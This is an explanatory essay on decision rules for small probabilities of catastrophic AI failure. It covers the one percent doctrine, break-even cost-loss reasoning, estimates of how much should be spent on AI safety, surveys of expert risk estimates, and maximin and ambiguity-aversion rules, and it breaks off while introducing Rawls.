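# When should a small probability of catastrophic AI failure be acted on as certain?

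## What does it mean to act on a small probability as if it were certain?

An as-if-certain rule calls for the same response to a possible catastrophe as to one that would be sure to happen without that response. People have used such rules in security policy, law, engineering and public health, and some now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known statement of one comes from Dick Cheney, then US vice president. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet briefed Cheney on a meeting in Kandahar, Afghanistan, where Osama bin Laden had talked with Pakistani nuclear scientists. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda towards a bomb,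 "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was about the response, "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence".

Cheney held that a one percent chance of this particular disaster called for the same response as a certainty, and he also set analysis aside. The first position doesn't require the second. Hospital staff may isolate a patient with a suspected infection just as they would if it were confirmed, and still send a sample to the laboratory. Suskind thought the separation of analysis from action was the real novelty, because American foreign policy had until then mostly kept them together.

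The phrase "one percent" is ambiguous. It could be a literal threshold, which would exclude a danger with a half-percent chance, or a figure of speech for any chance at all, in which case no estimate matters. Suskind leaned towards a very low threshold, describing the doctrine in another interview, The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, as making "mere suspicion" the standard. Nobody in government seems to have applied the doctrine literally. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) pointed out that the administration had not reacted to every one-percent threat as if it were a certainty.

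### Believing a claim and acting on it

Cheney's rule required the people in the room to accept that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, but not to believe it, and Cheney himself did not assert it. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that belief is not the only attitude that guides practical reasoning. A person may also accept a claim, which means taking it for granted while deciding what to do in a particular setting. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another. A person may accept things they don't believe and may not accept everything they do believe. Bratman also held that acceptance differs from mere supposition and from pretence.

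One reason to act on an unlikely claim as if it were certain is that wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm than wrongly accepting it. Suppose a host half remembers hearing that a guest is allergic to nuts. The host thinks the allergy is unlikely but leaves out the nuts anyway, because the dinner will be only slightly duller without them, and the guest may die if the allergy is real and the host ignores it. The host cooks as if the guest were certainly allergic, while still believing that the guest probably isn't.

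Acting as if a claim were certain does not require believing it, so as-if-certain rules do not ask people to deceive themselves. An AI developer can think a new model almost certainly harmless and still guard it as though it were dangerous. But accepting a claim in this way is justified only in the setting that called for it, and people who use such rules can easily overstep that limit. A government that plans as if terrorists have nuclear help does not learn from doing so whether they have it, and it cannot offer its own preparations as evidence. Accepting the claim when guarding a border also does not justify accepting it when starting a war, where the consequences of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting it are quite different.

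### The response function

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). An insurer can estimate the probability of a frequent event, such as a house fire, by counting past cases. When an event has never happened, its probability expresses how confident someone is that it will happen, given the evidence, and two careful people may give different figures.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example. If mathematicians could lower the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of a world population of a little over eight billion. That figure is an average, since the work would almost certainly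 change nothing but would have a one in a thousand chance of saving everyone. The calculation depends on the reduction in the probability, so lowering a 30% risk by 0.1 percentage points saves as many expected lives as lowering a 1% risk by the same amount.

The response function relates the estimated probability of a harm, *p*, to the amount done about it, *R(p)*. The full response, *R(1)*, is the one that would be warranted if the harm were certain. A rule is as-if-certain if *R(p)* = *R(1)* at some probability below 1. The function can take three simple shapes. A graded response rises steadily with the probability. A threshold trigger produces no response below a fixed probability and the full response above it. A flat response is the full response at every probability. In the table, the full response costs $100 million, the graded response is proportional to the probability, and the trigger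 is set at one percent.

| Estimated probability | Graded response | Threshold trigger | Worst-case planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 million | nothing | $100 million |
| 0.9% | $0.9 million | nothing | $100 million |
| 1.1% | $1.1 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 40% | $40 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

A threshold trigger therefore still depends on probability, but only on whether the estimate exceeds the threshold. Two analysts who put the danger at 2% and 40% would spend the same amount. If their estimates were 0.9% and 1.1%, on either side of the threshold, the decision to spend $100 million would depend on a difference too small for any estimation method to detect reliably.

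Worst-case planning, formally called maximin, means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to install a safeguard that is sure to work. The worst possible outcome is a loss of $100 million with the safeguard and the catastrophe without it, so the developer installs it without considering how likely the catastrophe is. The developer still has to decide whether to count the catastrophe as a possible outcome. Some planners decide this by setting a floor, the lowest probability at which they take an outcome into account, so their choice depends partly on probability.

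Expected-value reasoning sometimes favours a sudden jump over a graded response, because some precautions must be taken in full or not at all. Such a precaution is worth taking only above a break-even probability. On a graph this looks just like a threshold trigger, but the break-even probability moves whenever the precaution's downsides or the stakes change, while a threshold trigger stays where someone set it.

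AI developers mostly tie action to a model's capabilities instead of to an estimated probability of disaster. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises in advance to have stated safeguards in place if a model is observed, usually in tests, to reach a stated capability. Some of the forecasters quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reasoned this way about Mythos, a model that Anthropic, its developer, had voluntarily withheld. They took the withholding as evidence that a threshold of dangerous capability had been reached. Probability still matters when the threshold is set, because whoever picks it must have some idea of how much danger lies on either side.

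### What counts as catastrophe, and how likely people think it is

Catastrophic AI failure here means an event in which AI kills more than ten million people or permanently deprives humanity of control over its future. This includes both broad paths that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes, people using very powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. The definition excludes smaller accidents, and estimates of the probability depend heavily on that cutoff. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a panel of experts in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median probability by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

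People disagree about AI risk partly because they give probabilities for different events with different dates, but much of the disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

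Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models in November 2026, and their answers agreed far more closely than the researchers' had. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement does not settle the researchers' disagreement, because the models had probably absorbed published polls of experts in training, as Kauk warns. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

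Well-known individuals disagree at least as widely. Axios collected estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and between 10% and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers the outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in autumn 2026 of a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade. It contrasts this with the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a forecasting project whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

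More data will not settle the probability of AI catastrophe in the usual way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock improved forecasting by making experts state exactly what would happen and by when, and then waiting to see who was right. Harford observes that this method is not fully satisfactory when the prediction is that all humans will die. Smaller disasters can happen in the meantime, and we may learn something from them about larger ones, which is one attraction of the Outlook project. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

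A threshold trigger also depends on how much risk is too much, and people disagree about that too. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of whom had served in the US government. Asked for the chance that AI kills more than ten million people before 2050, 26% chose a figure of at least 10%, while most gave lower ones. The survey also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. 35% put the limit below one percent, 12% put it at twenty percent or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Of the 56 who gave definite answers to both questions, 61% judged the danger to be at or above their own limit. The respondents came through professional networks and may be unusually interested in AI risk, so the percentages are weak evidence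 about officials in general. Still, even within this group of people with similar careers, some set limits at least twenty times higher than others did.

A rule that needs no agreed number is appealing in these conditions. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, said in remarks reported by Fortune (2025) that extinction, or even the destruction of democracies, is so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable". His position is close to Cheney's, but he still sees a need to examine the probability. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he accepts that experts may disagree about probabilities but argues that some risks still need special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". That requires the kind of analysis Cheney had set aside. A 1% threshold would not settle the disagreement either. It is well below the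 AI researchers' median answer, but some of them answered zero, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimate of the danger by 2050 is exactly 1% if progress is slow.

### The charges against such rules

Critics and supporters of the one percent doctrine argued about its dangers as soon as Suskind's book appeared, and three of the criticisms apply generally to rules that treat a small probability as certain.

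The exploitation objection is that people will distort the probability estimate to get the response they want. If suspicion alone triggers the full response, anyone who can create suspicion controls a great deal of money and force, and anyone who can argue the estimate below the threshold can stop all precautions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind reported that Cheney would extend the reasoning to Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where the threat proved to be exaggerated.

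Treating small probabilities as certain would misallocate resources even if everyone were honest. Washington Monthly remarked that nearly anything has a one percent chance of happening, and no government or company can respond fully to nearly everything. Whatever it spends on one remote danger is unavailable for others, including some that are more likely or cheaper to prevent. Harford similarly complains that AI has drawn public attention away from nuclear war and pandemics.

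The remaining objection is that such a rule removes the reason to analyse the risk more accurately. Washington Monthly read the doctrine as a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis, but the problem arises even without bad motives. Economists measure the value of information by how much it is expected to improve the outcome of a decision. If the response is the same at 2% as at 40%, a study that could only move the estimate between those figures has no value for that decision.

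## When does weighing costs against probabilities already call for the full response?

People who weigh costs against probabilities often take full precautions against unlikely events, without needing a special rule for catastrophes. Weather forecasters have a simple model of such decisions called the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces back to the early twentieth century.

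Suppose a road authority decides each winter evening whether to grit a road. Gritting costs *C* whether or not ice forms. Leaving the road untreated costs *L* if ice forms and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of ice is *p*, leaving the road untreated costs *pL* on average. The authority should therefore grit whenever *C* is less than *pL*, or whenever *p* is above *C/L*. If gritting costs $1,000 and ice on an untreated road costs $8,000, the authority should grit at any probability above 12.5%.

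Few precautions work perfectly. If a precaution removes only a share *e* of the loss, the expected cost with it is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, and the expected cost without it is still *pL*. The precaution is worth taking when

*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If gritting prevents only half of the damage, the authority's break-even probability doubles to 25%.

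When the probability of ice is above *C/L*, the authority does exactly what it would do if ice were certain. Correctly weighing an all-or-nothing precaution therefore means acting in full above a threshold, which differs from one decision to another. Richardson cites estimates of *C/L* of 0.125 for gritting roads, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for aircraft fuel loads. If everyone making these decisions acted at a probability of one percent, most of them would pay for a lot of protection that cost more than it saved.

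When the possible loss is enormous, the break-even probability can be far below one percent. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million (Charles Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, 2025). At that value, a catastrophe that kills ten million people is a loss of $100 trillion. A $100 million safeguard that prevents a tenth of that loss has a break-even probability of one in 100,000. A developer who puts the probability of the catastrophe at half a percent is below Cheney's one percent threshold, but the safeguard's expected benefit is still 500 times its cost.

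Other precautions against the same catastrophe can have much higher break-even probabilities. If a year's delay in AI development costs $1 trillion and also removes a tenth of the loss, it breaks even at a probability of 10%. An estimate of 2% therefore justifies the safeguard in full but not the delay. Anyone who says that a 2% danger warrants "the full response" still needs to specify which response they mean.

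The break-even probability also depends on whose losses count. For a developer that stands to lose only its own $1 trillion business, the break-even probability for the $100 million safeguard is 0.1%, a hundred times society's. Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI laboratories do not take into account the risks they create for everyone else.

Richardson points out that the simple rule applies to people who care only about their long-run average expense. That suits a road authority, which makes the same decision hundreds of times, but human extinction can happen only once, so there is no long run to average over. Risk-averse people will usually pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as when they buy insurance. Their break-even probability for a reliable precaution is therefore lower than *C*/(*eL*).

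### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes the general argument that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of extinction by AI as "fearmongering" and called for attention to present harms instead. Price took no side on how likely extinction is, but objected that the editors had set the possibility aside without the expertise to rule it out as confidently as such stakes require.

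Price's argument is largely about the burden of proof and uses a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency-room doctors treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. In both cases, the side whose mistakes would do more harm has to meet the higher standard. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss existential risk from AI need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously, and that this asymmetry is not unfair.

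The break-even formula supports the principle. If *C* and *e* stay the same, a loss a thousand times larger justifies the same precaution at a thousandth of the probability. Even an expert who is 99% sure that AI poses no existential danger leaves a 1% chance that it does, which is a thousand times the break-even probability for the $100 million safeguard.

But the principle covers only the size of the loss, and the break-even probability also depends on the cost and effectiveness of the precaution. Listening to worried experts takes little effort, so even an extremely small probability of catastrophe is enough to justify it. Halting a technology requires a much higher probability, and we can't work out how high from Price's argument.

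Price's numerical comparisons are less convincing than the principle behind them. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, while its engineers put the actual risk near one in 100. Price argues that AI should be much safer than the shuttle, since the stakes are eight billion lives rather than a crew of seven, and suggests commercial aviation as a model. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. Price offers this as "a very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. But airlines reached that rate at a cost passengers were willing to pay, and we can't infer from this what a similar rate would cost in AI. The rate is also per flight, and AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight.

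### Precautions that come in degrees

A developer can buy a little safety research or a lot. To find the best amount, suppose that spending *x* leaves a share exp(−*kx*) of the original risk. This share is 1 when nobody spends anything, and each further dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains. A larger *k* means more effective spending. The total expected cost is the spending plus the expected loss that remains:

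*x* + *pL*·exp(−*kx*).

The next dollar always costs a dollar, and it lowers the expected loss by *kpL*·exp(−*kx*), which shrinks as spending grows. It makes sense to keep spending until the next dollar saves exactly one dollar. Setting *kpL*·exp(−*kx*) equal to 1 gives

*x* = ln(*kpL*)/*k*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds when *kpL* is above 1. Otherwise even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the best spending is zero.

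Suppose the possible loss is $1,000,000, its true probability is 1%, and *k* = 0.01, so that every $69 spent halves the remaining risk. The table shows what happens to people who each assume a probability, usually the wrong one, and spend the amount that would be best if it were right.

| Probability they act on | Spending | Expected loss that remains | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
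| 0.1% | $230 | $1,000 | $1,230 |
| 1% (correct) | $461 | $100 | $561 |
| 10% | $691 | $10 | $701 |
| 100% | $921 | $1 | $922 |

When the probability is 1%, treating it as certain wastes $361, while treating it as 0.01% leaves someone $9,439 worse off than necessary. Both estimates are off by a factor of 100, but the low one does 26 times as much damage. Rounding up adds about $460 of protection that is nearly useless because little risk is left to remove, whereas rounding down forgoes the first few hundred dollars of protection, which would have removed 99% of the risk.

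A certain loss warrants only twice as much spending here as a 1% chance of the same loss, because the best amount to spend depends on the logarithm of the probability. Each tenfold increase in the probability adds $230. Spending in proportion to the probability would be a serious mistake. For a 1% chance, that would mean spending 1% of the $921 warranted by a certain loss, or about $9. The total expected cost would then be over $9,100, hardly better than doing nothing.

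Rounding up still makes sense only to a point. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on information security is never more than about 37% of the expected loss it protects against. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to controls on AI agents. The same limit holds for the formula above. If the true probability is 1%, the expected loss is $10,000, and the $921 spent by treating failure as certain is only 9% of it. If the true probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1,000, and $921 is far too much, at 92% of it.

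### Assumptions that make rounding up cheap

The example assumes that risk falls quickly as spending rises. If *k* is 0.0002 instead of 0.01 and everything else stays the same, halving the remaining risk costs $3,466 instead of $69. With a true probability of 1%, the best spending is $3,466, for a total expected cost of $8,466. Treating the loss as certain raises spending to $26,492 and the total expected cost to $26,542. Spending nothing still has an expected cost of $10,000. Rounding the probability up to certainty therefore wastes about $18,000, compared with about $1,500 for rounding it down to zero.

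The break-even formula explains the reversal for a person who will either do nothing or respond as if the loss were certain. In the original example, the full response costs $921 and removes nearly all of the loss, so it beats doing nothing whenever the probability is above about 0.09%. With the less effective spending, the full response costs $26,492, and its break-even probability is about 2.7%. The true probability is 1%, so the full response is better than doing nothing in the original example but worse when the spending is less effective.

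The example also assumes that the precaution's only downside is the money it costs. If the precaution creates dangers of its own, they may grow with spending to the point where responding as if the loss were certain is worse than doing nothing.

Nobody has measured how quickly spending lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, but experts have estimated the effect of efforts to reduce it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, surveyed 272 international experts about two scenarios, business as usual and one in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risk. The experts judged that these efforts would lower the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 from about 17% to 9% for AI misalignment and from about 22% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities. Even with these efforts, all 24 risks in the study stayed at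 5% or higher. The experts expected the efforts to roughly halve the largest risks, which is much less than the 99% reduction from the best spending in the example.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among safety research, research into more capable models, and services for customers. The developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and customers lose about two months of services. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. In both cases, more than half of the original probability remains after a substantial sacrifice. Gan says the scenario is built on judgments about risk, so these figures are not estimates of the real danger.

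If a precaution removes only half of the risk, its break-even probability doubles, but for a cheap safeguard it is still tiny. Limited effectiveness matters more when the question is how much to spend, because the case for spending as if catastrophe were certain depends on what the last dollars achieve. A developer who has already bought the effective measures may find that spending that much means paying for a great deal that doesn't work.

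### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

Jones applies this kind of model to the whole US economy, asking what share of GDP people should give up to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. As in the example, the risk falls exponentially with spending, but here some risk remains however much people spend. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over about ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

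Optimal spending in this baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how this figure changes when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can eliminate only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
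| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with random values for the uncertain quantities, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was very low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones has since stressed more modest figures. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In a February 2026 talk, Jones called $100 billion, a third of one percent of GDP, "easy to justify".

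The larger figures conflict with Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline from Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, more than three times as much. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP. The discrepancy arises because the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted all ten years and kept the other baseline values, even the first dollar would be worth spending only if the initial risk were above roughly 2.5%.

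The $100 billion proposal is easier to defend, because we can calculate how much it would have to achieve. Over ten years it would cost $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each person in the United States. At $10 million a life, it pays for itself if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. In Jones's baseline, that money would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points. But that figure is extrapolated from the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, and the best safety projects are probably much more effective than the average project in such a large programme. The case for the proposal therefore depends at least as much on whether there is useful work to fund as on whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

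Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley count only disasters that kill at least five billion of the world's roughly nine billion people, so an average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They argue that many precautions pass an ordinary cost-benefit test at this level of risk, even if future generations don't matter. The estimates don't have to be accurate, since a precaution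 often passes as long as the risk exceeds some low value.

Counting future generations fully would make *L* so large that the break-even probability of almost any precaution would be close to zero. Weighing would then call for the full response to nearly any possibility of extinction, much as worst-case planning does. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should therefore not rely on such arguments, because acting on them would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They think most voters would not accept that.

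A high risk of extinction can also make *L* smaller. If several dangers threaten humanity at once, preventing one is worth less, because another may kill the same people soon afterwards. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who expect humanity to die out have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. The simple formula holds *L* fixed, so under it a higher *p* always strengthens the case for a precaution.

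Not building very powerful AI gives up more than any other precaution, since it means losing whatever benefits the technology would bring. Jones has also estimated the break-even probability for this choice, assuming an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone once at the start. People should accept a risk of up to 33% if each doubling of income adds the same amount to their well-being. If extra income loses its value faster, the limit drops to 2% or less. It rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, because people would then be trading one risk of death for another.

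Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI if some of the risk could not be removed. They find that the planner would favor development despite that risk only if well-being can grow without limit as people get richer. So two people who both put the risk at 10% could agree to fund safety research but disagree about building the technology, because one expects great wealth to improve well-being much more than the other does.

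## Is planning for the worst case justified when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

A break-even probability is useful only to someone who can tell whether the real probability lies above or below it. A road authority can judge this for ice by looking up how often it formed on similar nights, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and expert estimates of their probability range from almost zero to almost one.

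Economists would say that the road authority faces risk and the AI developer faces uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, traces the distinction to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who both drew it in 1921. People face risk when they can put a probability on each possible outcome, and uncertainty when they know what might happen but not how likely it is. Keynes treated roulette as risk, but he wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years.

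Many real problems lie somewhere in between. An official may be confident that a probability is between 1% and 5% but unable to narrow it further, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Sometimes the range is enough to decide on. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even at the low end. When the range is too wide to settle the decision, officials have no agreed method. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to US rule-making since 1981, but according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), decision science has not yet produced a consensus on how to analyse uncertain catastrophes.

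Some economists deny that uncertainty is a separate problem. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that dogs' choices also imply probabilities, and that this doesn't make those probabilities a sound basis for action.

A thought experiment in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) also counts against Friedman's view. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Ellsberg found that many thoughtful people stood by these choices on reflection,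 including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice the choices violate. These informal observations show only that sensible people treat uncertainty differently from risk. Ellsberg left open whether they are right to do so.

### Choosing without a single probability

Suppose a developer has built a powerful system that may be safe or catastrophic. The developer can release it as it is, release it with safeguards, or halt. The payoffs in the table are in arbitrary units.

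| Option | System is safe | System is catastrophic | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 80 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of proceeding is 100 − 10,100*p* without safeguards and 80 − 1,080*p* with them. Halting is always worth 0. A developer who maximises expected value therefore proceeds without safeguards when *p* is below about 0.22%, uses safeguards between 0.22% and 7.4%, and halts above that.

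A developer who uses maximin compares only the worst payoff of each option. Halting has the best worst payoff, so the developer halts whatever the value of *p*.

Minimax regret, a rule that Savage suggested, accounts for missed opportunities. An option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same state of the world. Halting has a regret of 100 when the system is safe, and using safeguards has a regret of 1,000 relative to halting when the system is catastrophic. The developer picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again halting.

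The two rules lead to different choices when the benefits are larger. Suppose a safe system is worth 1,500 without safeguards and 900 with them, and the other payoffs stay the same. The largest possible regret is then 1,500 for halting but only 1,000 for safeguards, so minimax regret favours safeguards, while maximin still favours halting. Oddly, removing an option that the developer was not going to take can change which of the other two minimax regret favours. If the law forbids proceeding without safeguards, the largest regret for halting falls to 900, below the 1,000 for safeguards, and the rule favours halting.

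Neither rule uses even a rough estimate of the probability. *Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) analyses a rule that does. The decision-maker starts with a set of plausible probabilities, calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning if the set contains just one probability, and maximin if it contains every probability from 0 to 1.

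The rule accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, where most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The share of black balls could be anything from zero to two thirds, so the lowest expected winnings are $33 for red and $0 for black. They are $67 for "black or yellow", because 60 of the 90 balls are known to be black or yellow, and $33 for "red or yellow", because there may be no yellow balls.

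Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if following this rule. The distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion: a person who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture is a hedge. The proof shows that the rule is coherent, but people still have to decide which probabilities are plausible. In the developer's case, only the top of the plausible range affects the choice. If the range runs from 0.1% to 5%, the lowest expected values are −405 for proceeding, 26 for safeguards and 0 for halting, so the developer uses safeguards. If the range extends to 10%, the figures are −910, −28 and 0, so the developer halts.

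### Giving the worst case extra weight

Ellsberg proposed a compromise for people who don't fully trust their best estimate of the probabilities. They average an option's expected value under that estimate with its lowest expected value under any estimate they find reasonable. The less they trust their best estimate, the more weight they put on the lower figure.

Suppose the developer's best estimate is 1% but the developer cannot rule out even certain catastrophe. The lowest reasonable expected value is then simply the worst payoff. If *d* is the extra weight on that payoff, each option is worth

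(1 − *d*) × (expected value at 1%) + *d* × (worst payoff).

At 1%, proceeding without safeguards is worth −1 even with no extra weight. Safeguards have an expected value of 69.2, which falls to 69.2 − 1,069.2*d* with the extra weight. This is positive while *d* is below about 6.5%. Above that, halting is better, so the developer needs only a little distrust to switch from safeguards to halting.

Ellsberg imagined a critic who objects that giving the worst possibilities extra weight counts them twice, because the best estimate already includes them, weighted by how likely they seem. The objection has some force in this example, because an extra weight of 6.5% has the same effect as raising the estimate from 1% to 7.4%. A developer who thinks the danger is that high should say so. Ellsberg replies that the decision-maker wants an option that still turns out tolerably if the best estimate is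 badly wrong, even though they don't expect the worst. This is reasonable when the stakes are high, but it doesn't determine the size of *d*, and the evidence about AI doesn't show whether 5% or 10% is the right amount of caution.

Ellsberg also noticed that such rules favour familiar actions over new ones, sometimes even when the familiar action is very risky, because people think they know its dangers. The developer's table has this bias because it gives halting a payoff of exactly 0, as though nothing could go wrong once this developer stops.

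### Which possibilities belong in the table?

Other companies may continue if this one stops. Suppose there is a third state of the world, in which the developer's own system is safe but a reckless rival will cause the disaster if the developer stops.

| Option | System is safe | System is catastrophic | Reckless rival takes over if the developer halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −10,000 | 100 |
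| Proceed with safeguards | 80 | −1,000 | 80 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |

The worst payoff from halting is now −10,000, the same as from proceeding without precautions. The worst payoff from safeguards is only −1,000, so a developer who uses maximin will choose them. This change comes entirely from adding a column to the table, since the developer has learned nothing new about how dangerous the system is.

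Someone who weighs probabilities would also take the reckless rival seriously, but would ask how likely such a rival is. If the developer's own system has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, safeguards have an expected value of −28. Halting is better only if the chance of a reckless rival is below 0.28%, so at 0.01% the developer should still halt. Maximin ignores this probability, so its recommendation is the same at 0.01% as at 50%.

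If the developer adds a column for a state in which a rival causes the disaster whatever the developer does, the worst payoff is −10,000 for every option, so maximin cannot help the developer choose between them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended worst-case planning for some environmental dangers, but only for realistic threats. This restriction in effect sets a minimum probability because, as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some judgement of how probable it is.

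### The case for maximin and Harsanyi's objection

Maximin's best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. Rawls thought they would judge each society by how its worst-off members fare. As Sunstein explains, Rawls thought maximin suited only situations with three features: people know little or nothing about the probabilities, they care very little about gaining more than maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.

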